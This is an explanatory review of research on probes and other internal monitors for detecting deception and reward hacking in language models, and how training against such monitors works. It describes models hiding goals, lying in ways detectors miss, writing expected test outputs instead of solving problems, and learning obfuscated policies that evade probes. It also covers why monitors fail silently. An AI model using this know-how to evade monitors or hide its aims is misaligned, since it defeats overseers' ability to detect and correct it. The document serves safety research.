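On two benchmarks of sabotage by AI agents, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the strongest probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%. The best text monitors that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 97.7% and 97.6%.

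For the hidden-goal test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven organisms from the earlier study and trained an eighth. They asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it did not have. Each organism denied having any of these goals, so only the denial of its own goal was a lie. The researchers also removed the written reasoning so the probe could not get the answer from it.

The axial probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight organisms. It was 81% and 83% for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 63% for the mathematics organism. A much simpler method did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with the probe's 90.8%. This method compared how likely the model was to admit or deny a falsehood when asked whether it had responded truthfully. The organisms had learned to deny their goals, but their word probabilities still helped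 to separate false denials from true ones.

The researchers also tested the probes on false statements that they had not trained into the models. They asked models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects, on which such models are known to make false statements. All four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. This is closer to a natural case than a model organism is, but leaving out answers that the judge rated neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive made the test easier.

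### What changed between the studies

The two studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples for the probes | Facts, or questions about where cities are | 28 varied sources |
| Layers read | One | Six |
| Score | One reading per answer | Often the difference between two readings |
| Organisms | 13, from two versions of Qwen | 8, from the newer version |
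| Main measure | Balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC |
| AUROC on the organisms | 75% for both probes | 90.8% median for the axial probe |

The 52% and 99.7% figures differ partly because they are different measures. The last row suggests that the newer probes were also better at ranking lies above honest answers.

The extra data probably helped, since performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving up to the full training set of about 153,000 conversations. Probe design mattered less for most of the larger models, where the four designs scored within 5 percentage points of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial probe scored 98% and the linear probe 89%.

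More varied training data does not always help. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a broader dataset, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 84% to 81%. Hopkins and colleagues trained a language model to report its own lies. Its AUROC rose from 60% to 95% on the types of lie it had trained on, but reached only 70% to 75% on new types, and combining several types in training did not close the gap. They used about 5,000 examples per type, and their labels were much less certain than those in FIBS, so either the amount or the quality of the data could explain the difference.

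The circularity in the earlier test remains in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues. They kept only false denials that a monitor could recognise from the organism's written reasoning, and then hid that reasoning from the probe. The results therefore provide little evidence about a model that conceals its goal without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. The study also did not test for deceptive intent or for statements that are true but misleading, even though a model can hide a great deal without saying anything false.

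The mathematics organism shows how hard a low score is to interpret. Cooney and colleagues found that it reasoned about underperforming on nearly all unfamiliar questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not have believed it had this goal when they asked about it, in which case the probe was right not to classify its denial as a lie. The AUROC rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation included an example of the organism underperforming, which supports their explanation. The explanation is plausible, but they looked for it after the probe had failed. If researchers can attribute a probe's failures to missing beliefs, they need a way to check what the model believes without relying on the probe.

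Most FIBS conversations are also artificial, and only 5.5% include written reasoning. FAR.AI's follow-up, *SynthDeception* (2026), provides more realistic tasks for AI agents in several domains. FAR.AI tested both the original probes and new ones on these tasks. The scenarios are all still synthetic, so they can test whether probes work across more types of task, but they can't measure how often deception or false alarms occur in real use.

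### Detecting cheating instead of lies

A developer may care more about what a model does than about whether it is lying. Reward hacking means meeting a task's measure of success without doing what the developer wanted, for example by copying a memorized solution instead of solving the problem. An observer can often label reward hacking from the model's actions, without establishing what the model believes.

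Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking. Its researchers tested three open-weight models on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. They also report that the probes worked well on data outside their training set and caught cases missed by monitors that read the models' written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

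The researchers looked for a signal for cheating by subtracting the average activations for one type of simple, artificial coding example from those for another. They then searched for the internet texts that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

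This is evidence that the signal has something to do with cheating. It is stronger evidence than a pattern that nobody predicted, but such texts can be misleading, since the sentences that most activated random directions in BERT also seemed to follow patterns. The texts also don't show that a model "knows" it is cheating, as Goodfire's title puts it. A model could represent the subject of cheating because its task mentions hidden tests, without recognising its own conduct as cheating. A probe that flags the right attempts is useful whether or not the model recognises that it is cheating.

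### What does a probe read?

A probe that detects lies may be responding to the truth of a statement, the model's beliefs, the role it is playing or something else in the conversation. The table shows how a truth probe would classify a false statement in three situations, depending on what it reads:

| What the probe reads | Honest mistake | Lie | Playing a character who believes the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
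| Whether the statement is true | False | False | False |
| What the model normally believes | True | False | False |
| What the current character believes | True | False | True |
| What the model is about to say | True | True | True |

The first three possibilities give the same result for a lie, so a test that contains only lies and honest true statements cannot distinguish them. With contextual falsehoods, a probe could also recognise a contradiction between two parts of the conversation without detecting what the model believes. A high score alone does not show that the probe depends on anything the model has learned, because probes can also do well on networks with random weights.

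Herrmann and Levinstein (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. A model may well learn to keep track of what is true, because this could help it achieve other goals. But a probe that separates true from false statements in one dataset may be detecting some other difference between them.

The question arises in practice when models role-play. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives the example of a model that normally says the Earth orbits the Sun but asserts the opposite when playing Aristotle. The role might change only the model's words, or also what it represents as true.

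*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) tested models from four families in the role of a European scholar in the year 1500. In this role, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at that time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true" for these statements. This fits the last two rows of the table (the probe follows the character or the coming answer) better than the first two.

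Ghosh then removed the directions that the truth probes read. If the role changed the models' answers through these directions, removing them should have restored the normal answers, but the role's effect fell by only 0% to 13%. At the point where the model gives its answer, a probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer, but the activity it read caused only 1% to 18% of the role's effect.

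Ghosh is confident about the effect of the role but less confident about the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and the model may also hold the same information in a form they do not capture. The effect is worrying for lie detection even if the mechanism turns out to be different, because a detector that looks for a conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true will find none if both change with the role.

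Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar problem with the organism they trained themselves. When its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer, it secretly steered questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. It denied the goal to both groups, but the probe's AUROC was 99.7% for denials to enterprise customers and only 75% for denials to free-tier users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free-tier users.

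The free-tier version of the model may not have believed that it had the goal, in which case its denial was not a lie. If so, an auditor who happened to ask as a free-tier user would be reassured by a probe that was working correctly, even though the same model was misleading other customers.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) found that the measured direction for a trait such as assertiveness differed between personas. Probes built for a model's usual assistant persona may therefore become less accurate when the model takes on another one.

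Other research suggests that deception has several signals rather than one general one. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), training examples based on a list of deception types raised probes' AUROC by an average of 10.8 percentage points across ten datasets, but different types required different probes. A developer would have to know what kind of deception to expect, or run several probes and handle the false alarms from all of them.

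A probe can be worse than guessing at detecting lies. In a lie-detection contest described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia* retrospective, each of the five linear probes tested gave significantly inverted readings on at least one new dataset, meaning that it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

### How many alarms would be correct?

In one of FAR.AI's tests, two organisms gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The axial probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the share of flagged answers that are lies is

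$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.001}{0.94 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times 0.999} \approx 3\%$$

Among 100,000 answers, for example, 100 would be lies, and the probe would catch 94 of them. It would also flag 2,997 of the 99,900 honest answers, or about 32 false alarms for every lie caught.

The same probe is much more useful where lies are common:

| Lies per 1,000 answers | Share of flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|
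| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 500 | 97% |

This is one reason a probe for reward hacking may be practical during training. If at least half the attempts involve cheating, as in Goodfire's tests, a false positive rate of 3% produces few false alarms compared with correct ones. Lies are presumably much rarer in ordinary conversations. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

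The share of lies among unflagged answers also depends on how common lies are. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, about one unflagged answer in 16,000 is a lie, largely because lies were rare to begin with. If half of all answers are lies, about 6% of the unflagged ones are lies.

Developers can reduce false alarms by sending flagged answers to a second monitor. If that monitor also had 94% recall and a 3% false positive rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about half of the answers flagged by both would be lies. Together, the two would catch 88% of all lies. But their mistakes may well be correlated. If both monitors respond to honest talk about deception, the second will also flag many of the honest answers that the first one flagged.

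## What happens to internal monitors when the model changes or is trained against them?

An internal monitor can become less accurate when the model it reads changes, even if nobody is trying to fool it. Fitting a new monitor to the changed model often recovers at least part of the lost accuracy. Developers can also train a model against a monitor by penalising whatever the monitor flags. In some experiments this made models more honest, but in others the models kept lying or cheating and the monitor stopped detecting it. The outcome depended mainly on how many lies the monitor caught, how far training could move the model from its starting point, and whether the researchers kept updating the monitor.

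### From saliency maps to probes

A supplier can change a model's saliency maps because the model's outputs on real data do not determine its gradients. Probes have a similar weakness because they learn from examples in which several internal signals occur together, and those examples may not determine which signal a probe should read.

Suppose two signals in a model's activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are both 1 when the model lies and 0 when it is honest. The first tracks whether a statement conflicts with what the model represents as true. The second tracks a style of wording the model happens to use when it lies. A probe could read either signal or their average. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, all three probes would classify every training example correctly, and a fitting procedure that favours small weights would choose the average.

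The developers then retrain the model for an unrelated purpose. It still lies, but it no longer uses the wording. The probes now give these scores:

| Probe | Lie before retraining | Lie after retraining | Honest answer in the old wording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reads $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads the average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After retraining, only the probe that reads $h_1$ still works. This is the same problem as with two input features that always agree, except that it occurs inside the model. The model lies both before and after retraining, so its behaviour does not determine a probe's output. Researchers have altered activations so that probes and SAE-based monitors missed behaviour that persisted, and Barez and colleagues list this kind of evasion among the open problems of internal monitoring.

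But a probe learns from labels, so researchers can test it on new examples of lies, notice if it has failed and fit another. They can't check a saliency map this way, because they have no correct map to compare it with. In the example, a probe fitted to the retrained model would read $h_1$, because $h_2$ no longer separates lies from honest answers. This remedy depends on accurate labels, however, and lies are hard to label.

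The model may also need the information that a probe reads, whereas a supplier can falsify a saliency map by altering slopes that don't affect the model's predictions on real data. A model that lies well presumably has to keep track of what is true, so dropping $h_1$ would make it a worse liar. How much this protects the probe depends on whether it reads the copy of the information that the model uses. In Ghosh's role-play experiments, the directions that truth probes read accounted for only a small part of the role's effect on the answers, so such directions could probably change without much effect on what the model says.

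### Rounding errors

Even a model whose weights stay the same can give a probe slightly different numbers from one run to the next. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 if the computer works from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The order can depend on how many requests a service processes together (the batch size). The number format matters too, since shorter formats round more coarsely.

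Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often probes' verdicts change with batch size and number format. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews or spam messages from the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed.

After the models had written 20 tokens, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because the text had changed. A rounding error can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks, and the model then continues with a different text. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different tokens, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched.

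Probes are therefore very stable on identical text. The noise that displaced most of the top pixels in saliency maps was much larger than rounding error, so the probe and saliency results are not directly comparable. Khatri gives a good reason for the probes' stability: a probe assigns text to one of two well-separated groups, while a model selects from about 100,000 tokens, and the top candidates are often nearly tied. With one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size flipped 0.14% of the probes' classifications at the prompt but changed 2.1% of the models' first tokens.

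Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy figures. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. A company that has to justify an individual alarm should therefore check how often individual verdicts change. It can also run the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these, since they handle harder cases and use stricter thresholds.

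### Choosing a sparse autoencoder

An SAE-based monitor also depends on settings its designers choose, such as which layer it reads and how many features are active at once. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how these settings affect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue from there.

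One comparison used five SAEs of the same size at one layer of the model Gemma 2 9B. Attacks developed against models without an SAE succeeded in 0.9% of cases when about 11 features were active per token. The success rate rose steadily with the number of active features, to 21.2% at about 310. Among the layers tested, intermediate ones gave the best balance between resistance to attack and normal performance.

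This experiment measured how the model behaved with an SAE inserted. It did not test whether a monitor's readings were stable, but it gives reason to doubt that a result for one SAE will hold for another, even at the same layer of the same model. Saiyed and colleagues address the stability of readings by citing earlier work in which small changes to an input altered the SAE's features.

### Retraining with no penalty

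Developers regularly train models further, and this can degrade a probe that isn't used in that training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe while a model learned to code by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The probe read information given in the prompt and had nothing to do with deception. Its score fell at every step measured, from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe refitted at each step fell only to 0.792.

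Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The other half may remain because the model lost some of the information, or because it held the information in a form that this kind of probe detects less well.

The decay can also be a sign that a model's refusals are weakening. Training a model on harmless examples sometimes makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) followed 40 training runs on eight models, of which 22 ended with weaker refusals. In those 22, a frozen probe (one left as it was before the training) typically found half the original separation between harmful and harmless requests after 200 training examples. By the end, the separation was 45% of its original size.

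After 200 examples, in seven of the eight models, every run that would end with weaker refusals had already lost more of the separation than any run that would not. A developer who sees a probe decay this quickly has reason to test the model's behaviour again. As the paper's title indicates, the models still represented harmfulness in a form that a linear probe could read, so the old probe's decay did not mean that the information was gone.

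It is hard to predict how much worse a probe will perform from the size of the change to the model. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe that scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with the models' original prompts scored between 0.16 and 0.73 after researchers adapted the prompts to a task. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests can keep working on a distilled version of a model, which has learned from a stronger model's answers. It also describes earlier work in which probes built for a base model often but not always worked on the chat version. It is therefore sensible to retest a monitor and its threshold after every update, since even harmless updates can change the false alarm rate.

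### Rewarding lies that go unnoticed

Training can also directly reward a model for evading a monitor. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) imagine a company that trains a model on reviewers' preferences. Most reviewers are cheap to employ but prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless something alerts them to the lie. The company can't afford to have experts check every answer, so it uses a lie detector to decide which ones the experts should see.

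To simulate this, Cundy and Gleave built a collection of about 65,000 conversations, each with an honest and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, a finance chief asks a company's chatbot whether anything unusual has happened. An internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The honest reply admits this and the deceptive one denies it.

They fitted a probe to 5% of the conversations and used it to label the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, an honest answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If a model lied at random and the detector caught a share $p$ of the lies, the average value of a lie would be

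$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

The average reward for lying falls below the reward for honesty once the detector catches more than a third of the lies, but in practice the detector had to catch far more. Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers to each question. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied in the large majority of their answers, often in more than 85%. The simple calculation fails because the models learned to tell the lies that the detector missed, each worth 2 points, rather than lying at random.

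With better detectors, the same method produced mostly honest models. So did DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers and gives the model no chance to experiment. These are three of the trained models:

| Training method | Share of lies caught by the detector | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

This means that keeping false alarms low can make training less safe. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught about 68% of lies, which is in the dangerous range. At a rate of 1%, it caught about 91%.

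### An anchor to the starting point

The result also depended on how strongly training held the model to a reference version of itself. Reinforcement learning often maximises

$$\text{reward} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability under the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge.

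For example, suppose the reference model tells an undetected lie 10% of the time and the truth 90% of the time. Reversing these figures would raise the average reward from 1.1 to 1.9, a gain of 0.8. The KL divergence would be 1.76. The gain exceeds the KL penalty when $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the penalty 0.18, but not when $\beta = 1$, which makes it 1.76.

Cundy and Gleave found this pattern with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. When $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and the share of lies fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. Changing $\beta$ made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. A high $\beta$ is only useful if the reference model is honest, and Cundy and Gleave started from chat models whose developers had already trained them to be honest.

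Throughout the experiments, the detector read the original model's activations on the text, not those of the model being trained. The trained models must therefore have evaded it through what they wrote. They could do this partly because the detector relied to some extent on the wording of an answer, much like the second signal in the earlier example.

The evasion was partial. Most lies by the model trained with the 57% detector scored just low enough to avoid the alarm, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend using a separate monitor, kept out of the labelling, to check whether a model has adapted to the first one. They also recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, a strong anchor, and methods like DPO that limit experimentation.

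These results all come from one collection of conversations and fairly small models. Lie detectors tend to work better on larger models, which would help. But a larger model may need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses, and developers of reasoning models have been using increasingly weak anchors.

### Cheating that nobody asked for

The simulated reviewers rewarded undetected lies, so it is not surprising that some models learned to tell them. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) studied a more natural case. A model learned to write code by reinforcement learning and discovered that it could write the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem. The researchers then added a penalty whenever a deception probe raised an alarm. They distinguish three possible outcomes:

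| Outcome | What the model writes | Why the probe raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A real attempt at the problem | There is no deception to detect |
| Obfuscated activations | Deceptive text | The activations have changed |
| Obfuscated policy | Deceptive text, usually with a justification for the cheating | The new text does not trigger the probe |

Obfuscated activations appeared with or without a penalty. The model's internal representations drifted during ordinary reinforcement learning, and the probe no longer detected them. So a monitor may stop working even if the developer keeps it out of training. The coding experiment above measured the same kind of decay in a probe unrelated to deception.

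The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. Taufeeque and colleagues prove that this is what one should expect from policy gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs. An outline of the reason starts from the average reward, $J$. If the reward $R$ includes a penalty that depends on the model's activations, changing the model's weights affects $J$ in two ways:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla R\big]$$

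The first term makes high-reward texts more likely. The second would change the activations so that the same text earned a higher reward. Policy gradient methods treat the reward as a fixed score for each text and use only the first term. They therefore don't directly train the activations to raise the reward, though the activations can still drift for other reasons.

Models behaved honestly when trained with a strong enough penalty and a strong enough anchor to the starting model. Taufeeque and colleagues write in the conference abstract that these settings "reliably yield" honest models, but in the summary on FAR.AI's website they write only that the settings "can yield" them. The result agrees with Cundy and Gleave's finding that an anchor helps, and it comes from a task that did not reward deception as such.

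### Updating the probe during training

Some methods do follow the second term, and adjust the model's weights directly to lower a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared a version that kept the probe frozen with one that adjusted the probe after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples each time.

The researchers started with two models that readily complied with harmful requests, and trained them with a penalty on activations that a probe associated with harmful answers. When the probes stayed fixed during training, the penalty fell to zero but the models went on giving harmful answers. Harmful answers became much less common when the researchers updated the probes during training. Both methods left the models' general abilities almost unchanged.

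They also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes for dishonesty. The test checked whether the model, under pressure to lie, contradicted beliefs it had stated earlier:

| Probes used in training | Honesty score |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.47 |
| One linear probe per layer | 0.63 |
| Several non-linear probes per layer | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes per layer | 0.75 |

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. For dishonesty, the new probes had an AUROC of 98% to 99%, compared with 99% for the original model. For harmfulness, the figures were 85% to 90%, compared with 88% and 89%. Training had put heavy pressure on the activations, but new probes could still read the information from them. This is the clearest evidence that probes differ from saliency maps.

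However, the test of the new probes was easy, because the examples in the main comparison came from the same collection as those used in training. The results show that the model still represents familiar kinds of lie differently from honest answers, but they do not show that a probe would catch the lies the trained model still tells.

The transcripts also make the fall in harmful answers less impressive. The models rarely refused. Many replies were broken text, and others misread the request. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The probes had specified what to avoid but not what a good answer would be. In the honesty experiment, by contrast, the model's answers stayed coherent and challenged false claims.

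### The case for keeping monitors out of training

Many AI safety researchers think developers should not train language models against interpretability tools. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train on a model's outputs but never on the methods they use to learn how it produced them. Training on such a method teaches the model to defeat it, so the method stops working when developers need it.

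Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (Highly Contingent!) Defense of Interpretability-in-the-Loop ML Training*, accepts this argument for language models but makes one exception for a different type of AI. If a system stored its beliefs and desires separately, as Byrnes thinks the brain does, a monitor could read the beliefs while the monitor's signal changed only the desires, so training would not directly distort what the monitor reads. Byrnes concedes that such a system could still learn to repeat a deception that first happened by chance and went undetected.

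A monitor is also worth more as a final test than as a training signal. Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating Against a Misalignment Detector Is Very Different to Training Against One*, imagines a developer whose training ideas produce an aligned model, one with the intended goals, only 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer uses it only to reject finished models, the chance that a model that passes is aligned is

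$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If the developer instead trains models to pass, and the test is easy to get around, nearly all of them will pass, so the chance will stay at about 10%. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a phrase. The test works on people who aren't expecting it, but not if a poster offers a million pounds for the translation, because then anyone can look up the phrase.

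MacDermott acknowledges that the advantage shrinks if alignment is rarer or the test is worse. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

### When training still helps

The calculation changes if training against a monitor makes the model more honest in general, and not just harder to catch. *When Should We Train Against a Scheming Monitor?* sorts the models that a developer might end up with into aligned ones ($A$), deceptive ones that the monitor catches ($W$) and deceptive ones that it misses ($S$). Training removes the middle group. If it favours neither of the others, the chance of an undetected deceptive model becomes

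$$\frac{P(S)}{P(A) + P(S)}$$

which is higher than before. Let $R$ be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetected deceptive ones. The risk of an undetected deceptive model falls only if

$$R > 1 + \frac{P(W)}{P(A)}$$

In the post's example, 60% of models are deceptive and caught, 30% are aligned and 10% are deceptive and missed, so $R$ has to exceed 3:

| | Aligned | Deceptive and caught | Deceptive and missed |
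|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After training, $R = 1$ | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| After training, $R = 3$ | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| After training, $R = 6$ | 95% | 0% | 5% |

The first row after training shows why people can disagree about the same numbers. The chances of getting an aligned model and of getting a deceptive model that nobody will catch have both more than doubled. A developer who would never release a model that the monitor flags gains nothing from using training to remove the flagged ones, but one who has to release something may see a benefit.

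The formula also requires a larger $R$ the more often a monitor catches deception in different versions of a model. Developers should therefore be most reluctant to train against a monitor when it finds the most deception to correct.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) that such training is at least worth studying. He points out that all training uses imperfect measures of good behaviour. Developers already train on what a model writes, although this too can reward behaviour that only looks good. Some goals are also easier to specify from a model's internals, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than only because it knows someone is watching.

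Nanda also doubts that there is much to lose yet, because lie detectors are not reliable enough to trust and developers have only recently begun to use interpretability when they assess new models. The evidence on deception probes supports the point about reliability. But if a detector is too weak to serve as a final test, training with it may also teach the model to evade it, as happened with the detectors that caught fewer than 70% of lies.

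In a reply to Nanda, Bronson Schoen argues that the important thing is to have a detector in reserve. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its written reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the monitor stops flagging problems, they have no other detector to fall back on. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that training against one kind of probe may leave others intact.

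### Which monitors to hold back

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recommends training on some measures of good behaviour and reserving others for evaluation. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, similarly argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment, so developers have to decide which ones to leave out.

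Frozen probes look safer if the aim is to preserve a working test. Nanda expected that developers could train against a frozen probe and then fit a new one that works, but worried that repeatedly updating the probe during training would eventually produce a model that no probe could read. The September 2026 experiments support his expectation, since new probes still detected harmfulness after training against frozen ones. They did not confirm his worry about updated probes, although longer or stronger training might. Only training against updated probes improved the models' behaviour, which suggests a reason to take the risk.

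A monitor left out of training can still become useless, because probes can drift far even without any penalty. Developers therefore also need to set aside labelled examples to fit and test a new monitor on the finished model. The reserved monitor also has to make different mistakes from the one used in training. Two probes fitted to the same examples may make the same mistakes. In the example with two signals, both would read the average and miss the same lie.

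The post on scheming monitors proposes estimating $R$ by training against some monitors and evaluating the model with others whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs. One commenter doubts that developers have enough monitors with unrelated mistakes to do this, and would keep all monitors as far from training as possible for now. Another thinks keeping monitors away from training is impractical for frequent failures that do little harm individually, such as deliberate underperformance, because developers learn little from seeing the same failure again and need models they can rely on for safety research.

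## Can interpretability show that a model is not deceptive?

Developers who keep a monitor out of training usually want to use it as a final test before release. Such a test can turn up evidence that a model is deceptive, and interpretability tools have already found hidden behaviour in commercial models. But these tools can't yet show that a model is free of deception, because nobody knows how often they would miss it.

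### Alarms and clean readings

If a tool flags a model as deceptive, investigators can check the result by repeating the reading on other prompts, searching the training data for a cause, or changing the activations to see whether the behaviour changes. If the alarm was false, these checks will probably reveal it, and the developer will have lost some time.

If an interpretability tool reads the wrong layer or has stopped working after an update, it can find no sign of deception in a deceptive model, just as it would in an honest one. Barez and colleagues call such failures silent, because a monitor that no longer tracks the concept it was built to detect raises no error. Fragile tools produce both false alarms and misses, but follow-up checks catch only the false alarms, because a result that shows no deception gives nobody a reason to look further.

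### What a clean reading is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, and has a detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest models. The table shows the results for 1,000 such models if the detector catches 90% of deceptive models, and if it catches only 30% of the kind that matters. (These rates count whole models, whereas the probe results reported earlier counted single answers.)

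| | Catches 90% | Catches 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deceptive models flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Honest models flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Deceptive models with a clean reading | 10 | 70 |
| Honest models with a clean reading | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of deception after an alarm | 67% | 40% |
| Chance of deception after a clean reading | 1.2% | 7.6% |

A clean reading from the better detector lowers the chance of deception from 10% to about 1.2%. A clean reading from the weaker one lowers it only to about 7.6%, so the developer learns very little. But an alarm from the weaker detector raises the chance from 10% to about 40%.

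In general, if $p$ is the initial chance of deception, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{odds after a clean reading} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-r}{1-f}, \qquad \text{odds after an alarm} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{r}{f}$$

The false positive rate hardly affects the value of a clean reading. If the weaker detector flagged 1% of honest models instead of 5%, the chance of deception after a clean reading would fall only from 7.6% to 7.3%, while the chance after an alarm would rise from 40% to 77%.

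Unfortunately, $f$ is much easier to measure than $r$. A developer can run the detector on many existing models, and if most of them are honest, the share it flags is a rough upper limit on $f$. Measuring $r$ requires models known to be deceptive in the way the new model might be.

Testing a deception detector also takes many deceptive models. To bring the chance of deception down to 0.1%, the detector would have to catch about 99.1% of deceptive models. Even if it never missed one in testing, the developer would need to test it on about 350 of them to be 95% confident of that rate. Cooney and colleagues tested their probes on 13 model organisms. At the same confidence level, a perfect score would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 79%.

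### Turning activations into text

The record on finding hidden behaviour is better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic describe a tool that they used in auditing the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations $h$ at one token and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover $h$. Training rewards the pair for a small error, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

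$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than using the average every time, and 1 if they are perfect.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on another Claude model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each of many texts. This produced an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without this initial training, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

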